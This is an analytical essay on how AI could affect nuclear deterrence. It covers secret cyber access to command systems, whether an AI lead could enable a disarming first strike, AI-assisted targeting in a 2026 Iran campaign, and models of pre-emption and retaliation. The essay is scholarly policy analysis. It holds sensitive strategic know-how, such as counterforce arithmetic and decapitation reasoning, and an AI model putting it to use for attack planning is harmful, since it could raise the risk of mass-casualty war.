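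The result depends heavily on A's confidence. If A sees a one-in-ten chance that the block will fail and that it will suffer the full 1,000 points of damage, its expected losses rise to 109 points. Fighting is then worth −14, and A would rather settle. Real attackers should have similar doubts. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, notes that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly, or not work at all, because its users never practise with it in realistic conditions. But an attacker might ignore these doubts. In the wargames described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, the greater danger came from players who trusted their cyber weapons too much and planned more aggressive attacks on enemy forces.

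Allies can make the misjudgement worse. A country protected by another's nuclear weapons may provoke its neighbours more freely than it would if it knew that protection had failed. If the protector holds the secret advantage instead, the risks it takes may look reckless to its allies, and they may begin to arrange their own defence.

Gartzke and Lindsay concede that governments will come to suspect hidden breaches and may become more careful as a result. But they expect governments to keep underestimating their own exposure.

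### When states reveal a secret capability

States sometimes reveal a secret capability for political gain. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that they are more likely to do so if they could develop a replacement and if the adversary might struggle to respond.

An earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), gives examples. After Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to expose Moscow's false account. The interception method was useful but not unique, and changing procedures and encryption across the Soviet air defence forces would have been slow and expensive. By contrast, American leaders in the 1960s concealed how well their navy could track Soviet missile submarines, because the Soviet Union could build quieter ones. A spy ring revealed the secret, and the United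 States needed years to regain some of the lost ability.

A state can also reveal what a weapon does while concealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let Soviet intelligence learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding it false technical details. As late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. The same approach would be harder with a software flaw, because a target that knew which system had failed could disconnect or replace it without understanding the attack.

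AI could change how states weigh concealing their access against revealing it. If a model can find a new flaw soon after the target repairs the old one, the attacker loses less by revealing its access. But the target can also use AI to search for the flaw it has just heard about. Access that depends on a planted component or a human agent is much harder to replace, so states would probably keep hiding it.

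Secrecy also limits what the attacker's own government knows. Green and Long note that many players in classified American wargames lack clearance for some of the secret programmes and have to trust that they work. One wargamer called such weapons "magic pixie dust". Officials might therefore enter a crisis with little idea of what their country could do to the other side's command system, or how reliable the method was.

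### Canopy Wing

Canopy Wing was a reported American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. An East German intelligence officer obtained classified documents about it, allegedly from a source in NATO.

According to Gartzke and Lindsay, the documents described jamming Soviet communications just before an attack so that the Soviet Union could not strike back. Other measures included short-circuiting equipment with microscopic carbon fibres and destroying command bunkers with precision weapons. Computer-simulated voices would replace real orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines with false ones. The planners also proposed using Radio Free Europe and Voice of America transmitters to create interference.

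Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone would have planned to disable Soviet command without also striking Soviet nuclear forces. The Soviet Union would eventually have restored its communications, discovered how the attack worked and expected a nuclear strike to follow. The United States could therefore have used the method only once, and would have had good reason to use it as part of a massive attack.

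Green and Long consider concealment the obvious choice because the programme promised a large wartime advantage and the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. They think the Soviet Union may have fixed them for its strategic nuclear forces in the mid-1980s.

The evidence is thin. The account comes from East German intelligence, and documents describing an intended capability do not prove that it would have worked. But if Soviet officials did learn of the weakness and repair it, they responded to a serious threat to nuclear command by fixing the system rather than striking first.

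### Four combinations of weakness and belief

Gartzke and Lindsay predict how a crisis would unfold from whether a rival has compromised a state's command system and whether the state believes the system is compromised. A flaw does not affect the balance until someone finds it. The table leaves out cases in which the state thinks it has repaired the damage.

| | Not compromised | Compromised |
|---|---|---|
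| **State believes it is safe** | Deterrence holds because both sides judge the balance correctly | War becomes more likely because the state relies on a deterrent it has lost |
| **State believes it is weak** | A rival can bluff it into concessions, or it may strike before it loses its weapons | A rival can coerce it into concessions, or it may strike before it loses its weapons |

A state that is compromised but believes it is safe has no reason to change its doctrine, yet its rival might still attack or refuse to back down. The secrecy problem can therefore lead to war without a frightened government rewriting its doctrine. Gartzke and Lindsay think the problem could arise between the United States and North Korea. Secretly disabling North Korean command would limit the damage if deterrence failed, but it would also make deterrence more likely to fail.

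If the target discovers a breach it cannot repair, the attacker can use the threat openly for a short time. Any deal the attacker extracts may not last, because the target can repudiate it once its command system recovers. A false alarm, from a faulty detection system or deliberate deception, could give a rival the same bargaining power without any breach.

The main uncertainty is whether the target would give way or strike. Stephen Cimbala, a political scientist quoted by Gartzke and Lindsay, fears that a leader who saw sudden holes in the warning system might pre-empt rather than wait. Gartzke and Lindsay think that bad news about the balance of power could equally encourage compromise. They expect the target to feel the most pressure to strike when it has discovered only part of the breach, or when its leaders are unusually willing to gamble to avoid a loss.

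Even a successful repair can leave the two governments worse off, because the target learns that its rival was preparing to disable its nuclear command. Gartzke and Lindsay expect this to feed a spiral of mistrust. A false alarm could have the same effect if the target believed it had fixed a real problem.

### Acting on a mistaken belief

A government that believes its command system is compromised has the same reasons to raise its alert level, delegate launch authority or strike early whether or not it is right. A real breach is more dangerous in one respect, because the attacker may also rush to use its advantage before losing it. But a mistaken belief may be harder to correct, because engineers can remove malware they find but cannot prove by searching that a large network contains none.

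Fear of falling behind might be enough to make a state change its nuclear posture. Su and colleagues argue that a state that perceives a technological imbalance could adopt launch on warning to preserve its deterrent, or add more AI and automation to its own nuclear forces.

Project RYaN, a Soviet intelligence programme announced within the KGB in 1981, shows how looking for signs of an attack can increase the fear of one. It was meant to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, including one intended to decapitate the Soviet leadership. By 1986 East German intelligence was using a catalogue of 292 warning signs, some as indirect as activity in the White House car park. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that officers abroad had to report alarming signs even when they doubted them. Their reports alarmed Moscow, which then asked for more.

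Schaefer and colleagues consider the fears exaggerated in hindsight. The KGB said in cables that the warning was for "retaliatory measures", but Fischer infers from the programme's logic that its real purpose was a pre-emptive first strike. In 1984 senior intelligence officers in Moscow and East Berlin worried about misleading indicators, a concern Jones links to the risk of Soviet pre-emption.

Other evidence suggests that Soviet leaders were less frightened than the RYaN programme implied. Yuri Andropov, who launched it, privately told East Germany's security minister in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but did not want to start one. In May 1983 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Politburo that he doubted the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* disputes the common story that a NATO exercise that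 November brought the superpowers close to war.

RYaN is also an imperfect example of a false belief in weakness, since it was mainly about American intentions. If the reports of Canopy Wing are accurate, Soviet leaders had some reason to worry about their command links, even though they overestimated the chance of an attack.

Americans had a similar fear in the late 1970s, though about the balance of nuclear forces rather than command systems. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, describes how Soviet missile modernisation made the United States feel increasingly vulnerable, and argues that the supposed window of vulnerability did not exist. The United States nevertheless responded with a massive military build-up and spent billions of dollars on warning and command systems in case of a Soviet surprise attack.

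## Whether an AI lead makes a disarming strike tempting

If Podvig is right, the American window of vulnerability never existed. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could create a real one. By the mid-2030s, he argues, the leading state might be able to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons and shoot down the rest.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are doubtful. They explained why in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in November 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes interviews on global risks. Pimpale's article came out seven months later, so they were discussing the general idea rather than his version of it.

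### Cheaper weapons and a counterforce gap

Pimpale lists six things an attacker must do at once: prevent a launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He thinks cost, rather than physical limits, has kept attackers from being able to do these things.

His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to neutralise it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the ratio favours the attacker. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the ratio would favour the defender.

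Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, mainly by automating engineering and office work. At the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales take another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by only 50 to 70 per cent. To reach a tenfold cut, AI would also have to remove 70 to 80 per cent of the remaining costs, which include materials, parts and the technicians who weld and assemble the rockets. Pimpale also argues that parts are overpriced. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000, but its components may cost only a few thousand.

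With cheaper hardware, the country leading in AI could afford a dense network of surveillance satellites, tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit and much more accurate missiles. Greater accuracy would allow smaller warheads, and Pimpale thinks this could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, making an attack easier for political leaders to contemplate.

Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a disarming strike would be most feasible as a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most nuclear states keep only some of their submarines at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland silos in under ten minutes, while he thinks leaders would need at least fifteen to order a reply. He draws on a 2006 scenario by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in which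 destroying 799 fixed targets in Russia takes 2,890 American warheads. He thinks only the United States or China could attempt such a strike, two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead.

In the essay, Pimpale expects AI to handle multi-day software tasks in the early 2030s. That forecast already looks too slow, since by late 2026 leading models often finished tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. But building and testing satellites and interceptors is harder to speed up, and Pimpale expects physical experiments to become the bottleneck.

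### Submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines at sea are the hardest weapons to find. Pimpale would start with radar satellites, which can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and add satellites that scan the water with pulses of light. In clear weather, these might find even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres. Both methods give only occasional glimpses, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine once a satellite had found it.

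Winter-Levy's objections are mostly physical. Seawater blocks nearly all electromagnetic radiation, only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and commercial shipping is making the oceans noisier. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. Most underwater drones have low endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. The defender can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay near home, where their own navies can protect them. He cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next twenty years and beyond.

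Pimpale says the US Navy could follow almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s, but Winter-Levy says it never tracked them well enough for a disarming strike. A partial ability to track submarines could still matter politically. Shanahan warns that AI that can reliably locate submarines could weaken a state's confidence that it can retaliate.

AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry nuclear missiles. Winter-Levy notes that satellites and intercepts already produce more data than analysts can process, and that photographs of military parades could help train a program to recognise the trucks. A truck that has driven at 40 kilometres an hour for thirty minutes since its last sighting could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If better surveillance cuts that time to ten minutes, the area shrinks to about 140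 square kilometres, so an attacker planning to bombard all of it would need far fewer warheads.

The same geometry helps the defender, because a truck that drives twice as fast quadruples the area an attacker must search. Lalwani adds that defenders can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks and, in a crisis, attack the satellites. AI might also improve the decoys. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who thinks AI may act as a "fog of war machine" that helps deterrence survive.

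### Certainty, rehearsal and adaptation

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that before ordering a disarming strike, an attacker would need to be nearly certain that it had located every submarine, truck and silo and had seen through every countermeasure. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the location of all of China's nuclear weapons. No one could check the system's answer by rehearsing the attack on the real targets.

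They also expect the target to adapt, often with simple measures that don't require AI as good as the leader's. Pimpale accepts that preserving the ability to retaliate is usually easier than defending against retaliation, but thinks AI would let the leader respond to each countermeasure faster than its rival could devise new ones. That is more plausible for software and satellite design than for tunnels and decoys, which a rival can build with ordinary labour while the leader is still testing its response.

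A rival's ability to adapt also depends on what it can see. Thousands of new satellites and interceptors would be visible long before they were ready, but Winter-Levy points out that a state might suddenly get better at analysing the intelligence it already collects without showing any outward sign. He and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could open dangerous periods in which one state is exposed and has not yet adapted. Even then, they expect testing, bureaucracy and political caution to slow the leader down. The United States, for example, did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons.

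Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way AI could disrupt nuclear command. Even delaying a launch order might give the attacker time to find submarines and mobile launchers, or let its missiles reach the silos before the order does. Pimpale thinks cyberattack is also the method of stopping a launch on warning that AI would help with most directly, though he expects it to cause confusion and delay rather than give the attacker outright control of enemy systems.

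The interview predates AISI's 2026 tests, which strengthen the case that AI can find the necessary software flaws. The tests do less to address Winter-Levy's other objections. An attacker that stays inside a nuclear command network for long risks discovery and possible retaliation, and can test its malware only on a model of the network built from incomplete intelligence.

Cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's instructions to launch if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Russia has a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Winter-Levy says it was designed during the Cold War to trigger retaliation automatically if the leadership was destroyed, while Pimpale says it passed launch authority to people in a bunker.

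### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose an attacker must destroy *N* launchers and has a probability *p* of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is *p*^*N*. With 100 launchers, that chance is 37 per cent at *p* = 0.99 and 90 per cent at *p* = 0.999. With 300 launchers and *p* = 0.97, nine survive on average, and the chance that none does is about one in 9,300.

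Real failures are unlikely to be independent. If one program locates every launcher, a single type of decoy might fool it everywhere. An attacker with a 97 per cent chance of destroying all 300 launchers and a 3 per cent chance of destroying none would also leave nine intact on average, but if the strike failed, it would face all 300.

An attack on command adds another factor, *r*, the chance that the surviving launchers receive a valid order. If each of *N* launchers carries one warhead and has a chance *p* of being destroyed, the expected retaliation is *N* × (1 − *p*) × *r*. With 300 launchers and *p* = 0.97, that is nine warheads if command works perfectly and 0.9 if *r* = 0.1. To get the same average by destroying launchers alone, the attacker would have to raise *p* from 0.97 to 0.997, which may look much harder than disrupting command.

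The average, however, conceals how command might fail. The table assumes that exactly nine launchers survive.

| Warheads fired in reply | Each launcher's link fails separately | All nine lose contact together or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 90% |
| 1 to 3 | 60% | 0% |
| 4 to 8 | Under 1% | 0% |
| All 9 | One in a billion | 10% |
| **Average** | **0.9** | **0.9** |

If command fails all at once, the attacker is more likely to escape retaliation, but it also faces a 10 per cent chance of being hit by all nine warheads. A leader who would find the loss of nine cities ruinous may refuse that risk, especially in peacetime, when the alternative is no nuclear attack. The 10 per cent is also a guess that nobody has tested in a real attack. If the leader thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 10 or 50 per cent, the chance of being hit by all nine rises to 30 per cent.

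The comparison changes if the leader expects war anyway. If *q* is the chance that the enemy will fire all 300 warheads, waiting means facing 300*q* warheads on average, and striking first means facing 0.9. On this measure, striking looks better once *q* exceeds 0.3 per cent. The measure is far too crude to guide action, since it ignores the people the strike would kill and the possibility of calming the crisis. But an unreliable disarming option becomes more tempting as war seems more likely. It also becomes harder to carry out, because an alerted enemy moves its launchers out of garrison and sends more submarines to sea.

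Nuclear strategists disagree about the value of a partly successful disarming strike. According to Winter-Levy, the dominant academic view is that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the rest could still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which he says has long been US policy, see a large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Advisers could therefore disagree about whether the same AI capability is useful.

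Missile defence would make a partly successful strike more attractive, and Pimpale considers it essential to the scheme. By his figures, the current American system has 44 interceptors, each 55 per cent accurate. If the interceptors fail independently, firing four at each of the nine warheads would stop all nine about 69 per cent of the time. The overall chance of at least one warhead getting through would then fall from 10 to about 3 per cent. But if each warhead came with four convincing decoys, the defence would face 45 objects with 44 interceptors, and its chance of stopping all nine would be below 1 per cent.

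Pimpale proposes putting about 100,000 interceptors in orbit and thinks a superpower could afford them once AI has cut costs. By contrast, Winter-Levy mentions a system that has been discussed, which would cost around $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

### Left of launch

"Left of launch" operations target missiles before they fly. The name comes from the way military planners picture a missile attack, as a timeline running from left to right. These operations include sabotaging parts, disrupting launch orders, blocking the exits of underground bases and bombing the launchers. Stopping missiles on the ground leaves fewer for interceptors to stop in flight.

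In the arithmetic above, bombing launchers raises *p*, and disrupting orders lowers *r*. A state might prepare these operations only for defence, but its rival would see preparations that could equally serve a disarming strike. Cyber operations make this problem worse because the attacker usually needs access to the network well before a crisis begins.

### AI in the 2026 Iran campaign

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested some of these methods on a large scale. American cyber operations came first. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that space and cyber operations disrupted communications and sensor networks, leaving Iran unable to "see, coordinate, or respond effectively" (Michigan Public, 2026).

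AI greatly sped up the US bombing of Iran. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and includes Anthropic's model Claude. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, Maven suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them, supplied coordinates and recommended weapons.

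On the first day, Israeli missiles killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials. *Hacked traffic cameras and US intelligence* (Shalev and Diamond, 2026) cites an Israeli source who described an AI-powered "target production machine" that turned camera footage, intercepted communications, satellite images and reports from human sources into precise coordinates for people to validate. Israel had hacked Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier. One camera showed where senior officials' bodyguards and drivers parked at Khamenei's compound, according to Lawfare, and intelligence officials set the time of the strike after learning that he would meet senior officials there that morning. Ynet's *'We knew Tehran like Jerusalem'* reports that Israel also jammed mobile phone antennas during the operation.

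How much AI contributed is unclear. The attackers had spent years penetrating Iran's networks, and the most detailed accounts come from unnamed officials who have reason to publicise their success. The system also depended on Khamenei's behaviour. Shalev and Diamond report that Israel had no chance to target him in June 2025, when he probably sheltered underground and stopped communicating.

Killing Khamenei did not disable Iran's missile force, which had fired at least 1,850 ballistic missiles by mid-April 2026. According to Western intelligence assessments described in The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says*, the force kept operating because of plans Iran made after the June 2025 war, which named replacements for senior commanders and let provincial commanders make more decisions on their own. Iran's new leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, became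 harder to find. Ynet's *Hasn't used a phone, computer for over 150 days* (2026) reports that by August Israeli and American intelligence were relying on spies and leakers to learn whether he was alive and where he might be.

Iran's launchers also proved hard to eliminate. In May, American intelligence assessed that Iran still had about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers and of its pre-war missile stockpile, according to Khaleej Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). The stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with an Israeli estimate that Iran began the war with nearly 2,500 ballistic missiles, since firing 1,850 of them would have left about a quarter. The 70 per cent includes some cruise missiles, but the mismatch suggests that at least one estimate was well off. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence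 says* reports that in November American officials put the number Iran still had at up to 2,500 and admitted that it was hard to track.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in July the American commander in the region said his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets. Iran was still attacking American forces in November. A target list contains only what the attacker has found, and some entries can be wrong. O'Connor notes that media reports attribute the strike on the school in Minab partly to outdated intelligence.

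### Iran and a nuclear-armed opponent

The attackers could tolerate missing many of Iran's missiles because none carried a nuclear warhead, and they could find and bomb the surviving ones over several weeks. A nuclear-armed state might retaliate within minutes, so an attacker would have to find and hit almost everything in the first wave. Iran's surviving launchers are a discouraging result by that standard, though the air strikes were never meant to meet it.

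The 70 per cent figure does not, however, show what share would survive a nuclear attack. It may include launchers that Iran dug out or repaired after the strikes. American planners also had too few bunker-busting bombs to destroy many underground missile sites, so they tried to seal the entrances instead. Nuclear weapons could do much more damage to the sites and to trucks caught in the open.

The strike on Khamenei probably applies better to nuclear states, whose leaders also have bodyguards, drivers and routines. It shows that a state with years of access to an enemy capital can sometimes find the leader and many senior officials together and kill them before they reach shelter. Russia appears to have drawn that lesson. It shut down at least part of a system protecting President Vladimir Putin after the war showed how AI could help target leaders, according to The Irish Times' *AI spying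 tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026).

Such a strike might disrupt a nuclear state's retaliation more than it disrupted Iran's missile fire, because nuclear states usually allow far fewer people to order a launch. But an attacker could not count on that. Iran reorganised its command within months of the June 2025 war, and Britain and Russia have spent decades preparing for the loss of their leaders.

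## How the more vulnerable state may respond

A government that fears a disarming strike can name replacements for its commanders, as Iran did. If it has nuclear weapons, it can also fire them before the attack comes. Whether that would help depends on how much damage it would prevent, and a first strike by the weaker state may prevent very little.

### The threshold for pre-emption

Suppose a government believes that an enemy nuclear attack will come with probability *q*. If the government strikes first, the enemy's surviving weapons do it damage *F*. If it waits and the enemy attacks, it suffers damage *S*. If it waits and the enemy holds off, it suffers nothing. Waiting costs *qS* on average, while striking first costs *F* either way. Pre-emption therefore pays only when *qS* is greater than *F*, or

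*q* > *F*/*S*

With *S* = 100 and *F* = 90, the government would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that an attack was coming. If a better first strike cut *F* to 60, that threshold would fall to 60 per cent. Even then, a government that thought an attack slightly more likely than not should wait, because striking first would start a nuclear war that might not otherwise happen.

The RAND economist Daniel Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He worried that if the threshold was low, the kind of ambiguous signs every warning system occasionally produces could make an attack look reasonable.

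Ellsberg's version also includes *P*, the harm a state suffers if it holds back and no nuclear attack comes. This harm could include losing a conventional war or facing an uprising at home. The threshold then becomes (*F* − *P*)/(*S* − *P*). With *P* = 50, it falls from 90 to 80 per cent in the first example and from 60 to 20 per cent in the second. If *P* is greater than *F*, striking first looks better even when the enemy has no plans to attack. A government that is losing a war can therefore become much more willing to use nuclear weapons even if its command system has not changed.

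The same rule produced the 0.3 per cent threshold in the earlier example of an attack on 300 launchers, where *F* = 0.9 warheads and *S* = 300. If one state's forces and command are weak, the *other* state's threshold is lower. This makes the weaker state more likely to be attacked, but does not by itself give it a good reason to attack.

The rule is only as reliable as the estimates a government puts into it. Nobody can measure *q*, and *F* may turn out higher than expected if the enemy has already put its forces on alert. A government can also change *q* while it deliberates, by negotiating or mobilising. Ellsberg's "wait" stands for the best available alternative to an all-out attack, so it could include a concession.

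### Reciprocal fear

If one state's threshold for attacking falls, its rival has more reason to expect an attack. That may push the rival over its own threshold, and the first state can foresee this. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asks whether this reasoning could lead two rational governments into war, with a small initial chance of attack growing through a "multiplier" as each side takes account of the other's fear.

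A simple model with invented numbers shows how mutual fear can raise the risk of attack. Suppose each government has a 5 per cent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and that fear adds half the chance the government assigns to an attack by the other. The first round of fear raises each side's chance to 7.5 per cent, the second raises it to 8.75 per cent, and it eventually settles at 10 per cent. If fear adds 80 per cent of the other's chance instead, because both governments have lower thresholds for attacking, each side's chance settles at 25 per cent.

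In an unequal pair, one reluctant state can damp the spiral, which depends on both sides responding strongly. Suppose the stronger state still adds 80 per cent of its rival's chance of attacking to its own, but the weaker state, which gains little by going first, adds only 10 per cent. The stronger state's chance of attacking then settles at about 10 per cent and the weaker state's at about 6 per cent.

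Schelling's interaction also requires some doubt about where the thresholds lie. If both governments knew that both thresholds were 90 per cent, a 5 per cent fear of attack would move neither of them, and neither's fear would add to the other's. Ellsberg suggested that the interaction matters most when both thresholds are low. AI could make it worse by leaving each side unsure how much damage the other now expects to suffer.

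### "Use it or lose it"

Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, cites the political scientist Vipin Narang's view that smaller nuclear states have incentives to "go early and go massively" before an enemy disarms them. This is usually called "use it or lose it".

A state can lose weapons without suffering more damage, though. Suppose a weak state's best first strike would destroy 5 per cent of a stronger rival's weapons. If damage falls in proportion, *F* is 95 when *S* is 100, so the weak state should be more than 95 per cent sure of an attack before it pre-empts. If the rival's remaining weapons could still destroy every city, striking first would save nobody at home, and *F* would equal *S*. As Ellsberg noted, waiting would then be no worse than striking first, even if the government were certain of an attack.

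Leaders may weigh these outcomes differently. They might care about punishing the enemy, and so see being disarmed without a reply as worse than an exchange that kills just as many of their own people. If that adds 20 points to *S*, the threshold for a state with *F* = 100 falls from 100 to 83 per cent. Leaders may also care more about their own survival than their country's. A ruler who expects to die in a decapitation strike, but could reach a bunker before the enemy retaliated for a first strike, has a personal threshold well below the national one.

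Losing a conventional war would further lower the weaker state's threshold for using nuclear weapons first. Lawfare lists an unfavourable conventional balance among the reasons a great power might want options for first use. Another is an authoritarian government's fear that a badly fought war will bring it down, though scholars have done little to develop this reason. The weaker state might also fire one or a few nuclear weapons to frighten its opponent into stopping. The rule for all-out pre-emption does not cover this choice.

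Even Hellan Larsen, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, built a game-theoretic model of nuclear first use between states that are unequal in both nuclear and conventional forces. In the model, the stronger nuclear power has a reason to strike first because doing so can limit the damage it suffers. The conventionally weaker state's reason is to coerce its opponent with limited nuclear use.

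Yet in Larsen's model, no war occurs if both sides know exactly how unequal they are, even when the inequality is extreme. When the two sides are uncertain about the inequality, nuclear war can start in several ways. Larsen relates these to the United States and North Korea, India and Pakistan, and the United States and Russia, three pairs with very different balances of force.

Larsen's result probably has the same explanation as Gartzke and Lindsay's cyber commitment problem. A weak state that knows how weak it is can concede enough to make an attack pointless, but it cannot do that if the stronger side's main advantage is secret. If Larsen is right, AI does more harm by hiding the balance of power than by shifting it. But the result depends on governments calculating correctly and trusting any bargain they reach. A state that expects its rival's lead in AI to keep growing might doubt that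 a bargain would last, and prefer to fight while it still can.

### Protecting the ability to retaliate

A vulnerable state has several options short of pre-emption. They work mainly by persuading the stronger state that a disarming strike would fail, which raises that state's *F* and therefore its threshold. They help much less once an attack has begun, because retaliation cannot stop warheads already in the air.

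| Response | What it protects | What stays exposed | Accident risk it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More weapons** | A minimum number of survivors | The command system | More weapons to guard and more crews to supervise |
| **Dispersal** | Launchers whose bases the enemy knows | Links to scattered units | Mishaps on the move, theft, and an enemy that mistakes dispersal for preparation to attack |
| **Launch on warning** | Silos and other fixed launchers | Sensors, leaders and links, all of which must work within minutes | Launch on a false alarm |
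| **Pre-delegation** | Retaliation after leaders die or lose contact | The weapons | Launch by a mistaken or disobedient commander |
| **Automated retaliation** | Retaliation after leaders and normal links are gone | The weapons, and the system's own sensors and software | Launch, or transfer of launch authority, through a technical fault |

The more vulnerable state may build more weapons. Schelling observes in *The strategy of conflict* (1980) that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual case for limiting missile numbers, because what matters is how many missiles would survive an enemy first strike. Suppose each attacking warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target. An attacker that fires one warhead at each of 100 missiles leaves about 30. If the defender has 300 missiles, the attacker must fire two warheads at each, or 600 in total, to leave about 27. Tripling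 the arsenal therefore means the attacker needs six times as many warheads to leave roughly the same number of missiles.

Extra weapons do far less for a state whose weak point is command. If the command system works or fails as a whole, and the surviving missiles have a one-in-ten chance of receiving an order, tripling the arsenal triples the expected retaliation, but the chance of no retaliation stays at 90 per cent.

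The type of weapon also matters. Ellsberg's example was a plan to put intermediate-range American missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites, where they would be slow to launch. A surprise Soviet attack could have destroyed them easily, so they would have added little to American retaliation, though they would have added a good deal to an American first strike. Soviet leaders would then have had more to lose by waiting and more reason to think the Americans might strike first. A vulnerable state that buys more exposed missiles could make the same mistake.

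The more vulnerable state may disperse its nuclear forces. If its weapons can survive an hour of confusion, the government can use that hour to find out what has happened. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". Ellsberg similarly preferred Polaris submarines, bombers on airborne alert and mobile or hardened missiles, provided that they did not also make a first strike much more effective.

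Scattering weapons makes them harder to hit but also harder to command. A launcher in a forest cannot rely on the buried cable that serves its base, so it needs radio or satellite links, which an enemy can jam and which may reveal its position. States that normally store warheads apart from missiles also have to bring them together for dispersal to work, which removes one of their safeguards during a crisis. An adversary watching by satellite cannot easily tell whether missile trucks leaving their garrison are going into hiding or preparing to fire.

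**Launch on warning.** A state that adopts launch on warning has to decide how much evidence of an attack it needs before launching. Schelling's *The strategy of conflict* gives the example of a warning system that can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. Spending more on the system can reduce both errors, but for a given system, guarding against one error makes the other more likely.

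The chance that an alarm is right also depends on how likely an attack was to begin with. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of days. In a crisis where the chance of an attack that day is one in 100, an alarm is right half the time, which would not justify pre-emption even at the 60 per cent threshold. In peacetime, with a daily chance of one in 100,000, an alarm is right about one time in a thousand. If a second, independent system of the same quality also gives the alarm, the chance that the attack is real rises to 99 per cent in the crisis, but only about 9 per cent in peacetime.

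Launch on warning is also a poor remedy for a weak command system, since it needs that system to work at its fastest. An attacker that used AI to delay a warning report or disrupt the leaders' conference for ten minutes could prevent a timely launch without attacking any missiles.

**Pre-delegation** gives commanders the authority to launch in advance, so they do not need to reach the leader during an attack. If an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of killing or cutting off a single leader, retaliation has a 20 per cent chance of going ahead. If twenty commanders can each act alone, and the attacker has the same 80 per cent chance against each, the chance that at least one can still order retaliation is about 99 per cent. But if each of the twenty has a one-in-a-thousand chance of launching wrongly during the crisis, the chance that at least one does so is about 2 per cent. For a government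 that thinks a decapitation strike unlikely, this risk could easily be the greater danger.

The danger pre-delegation adds depends on its conditions. A commander who may fire only after nuclear explosions on home soil has fewer chances to make a mistake than one who may fire after losing contact with the capital. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances.

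### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, combined automation with pre-delegation. Schwartz and Horowitz describe it as semi-autonomous. Once officials had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. After detecting one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, the leaders were presumed dead and launch authority passed to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

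On this account, Perimeter left the final decision to a person. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that experts still disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most of the accounts he draws on, Perimeter would also have fired communication rockets to pass the launch order to distant commanders. It relied on fixed rules rather than AI.

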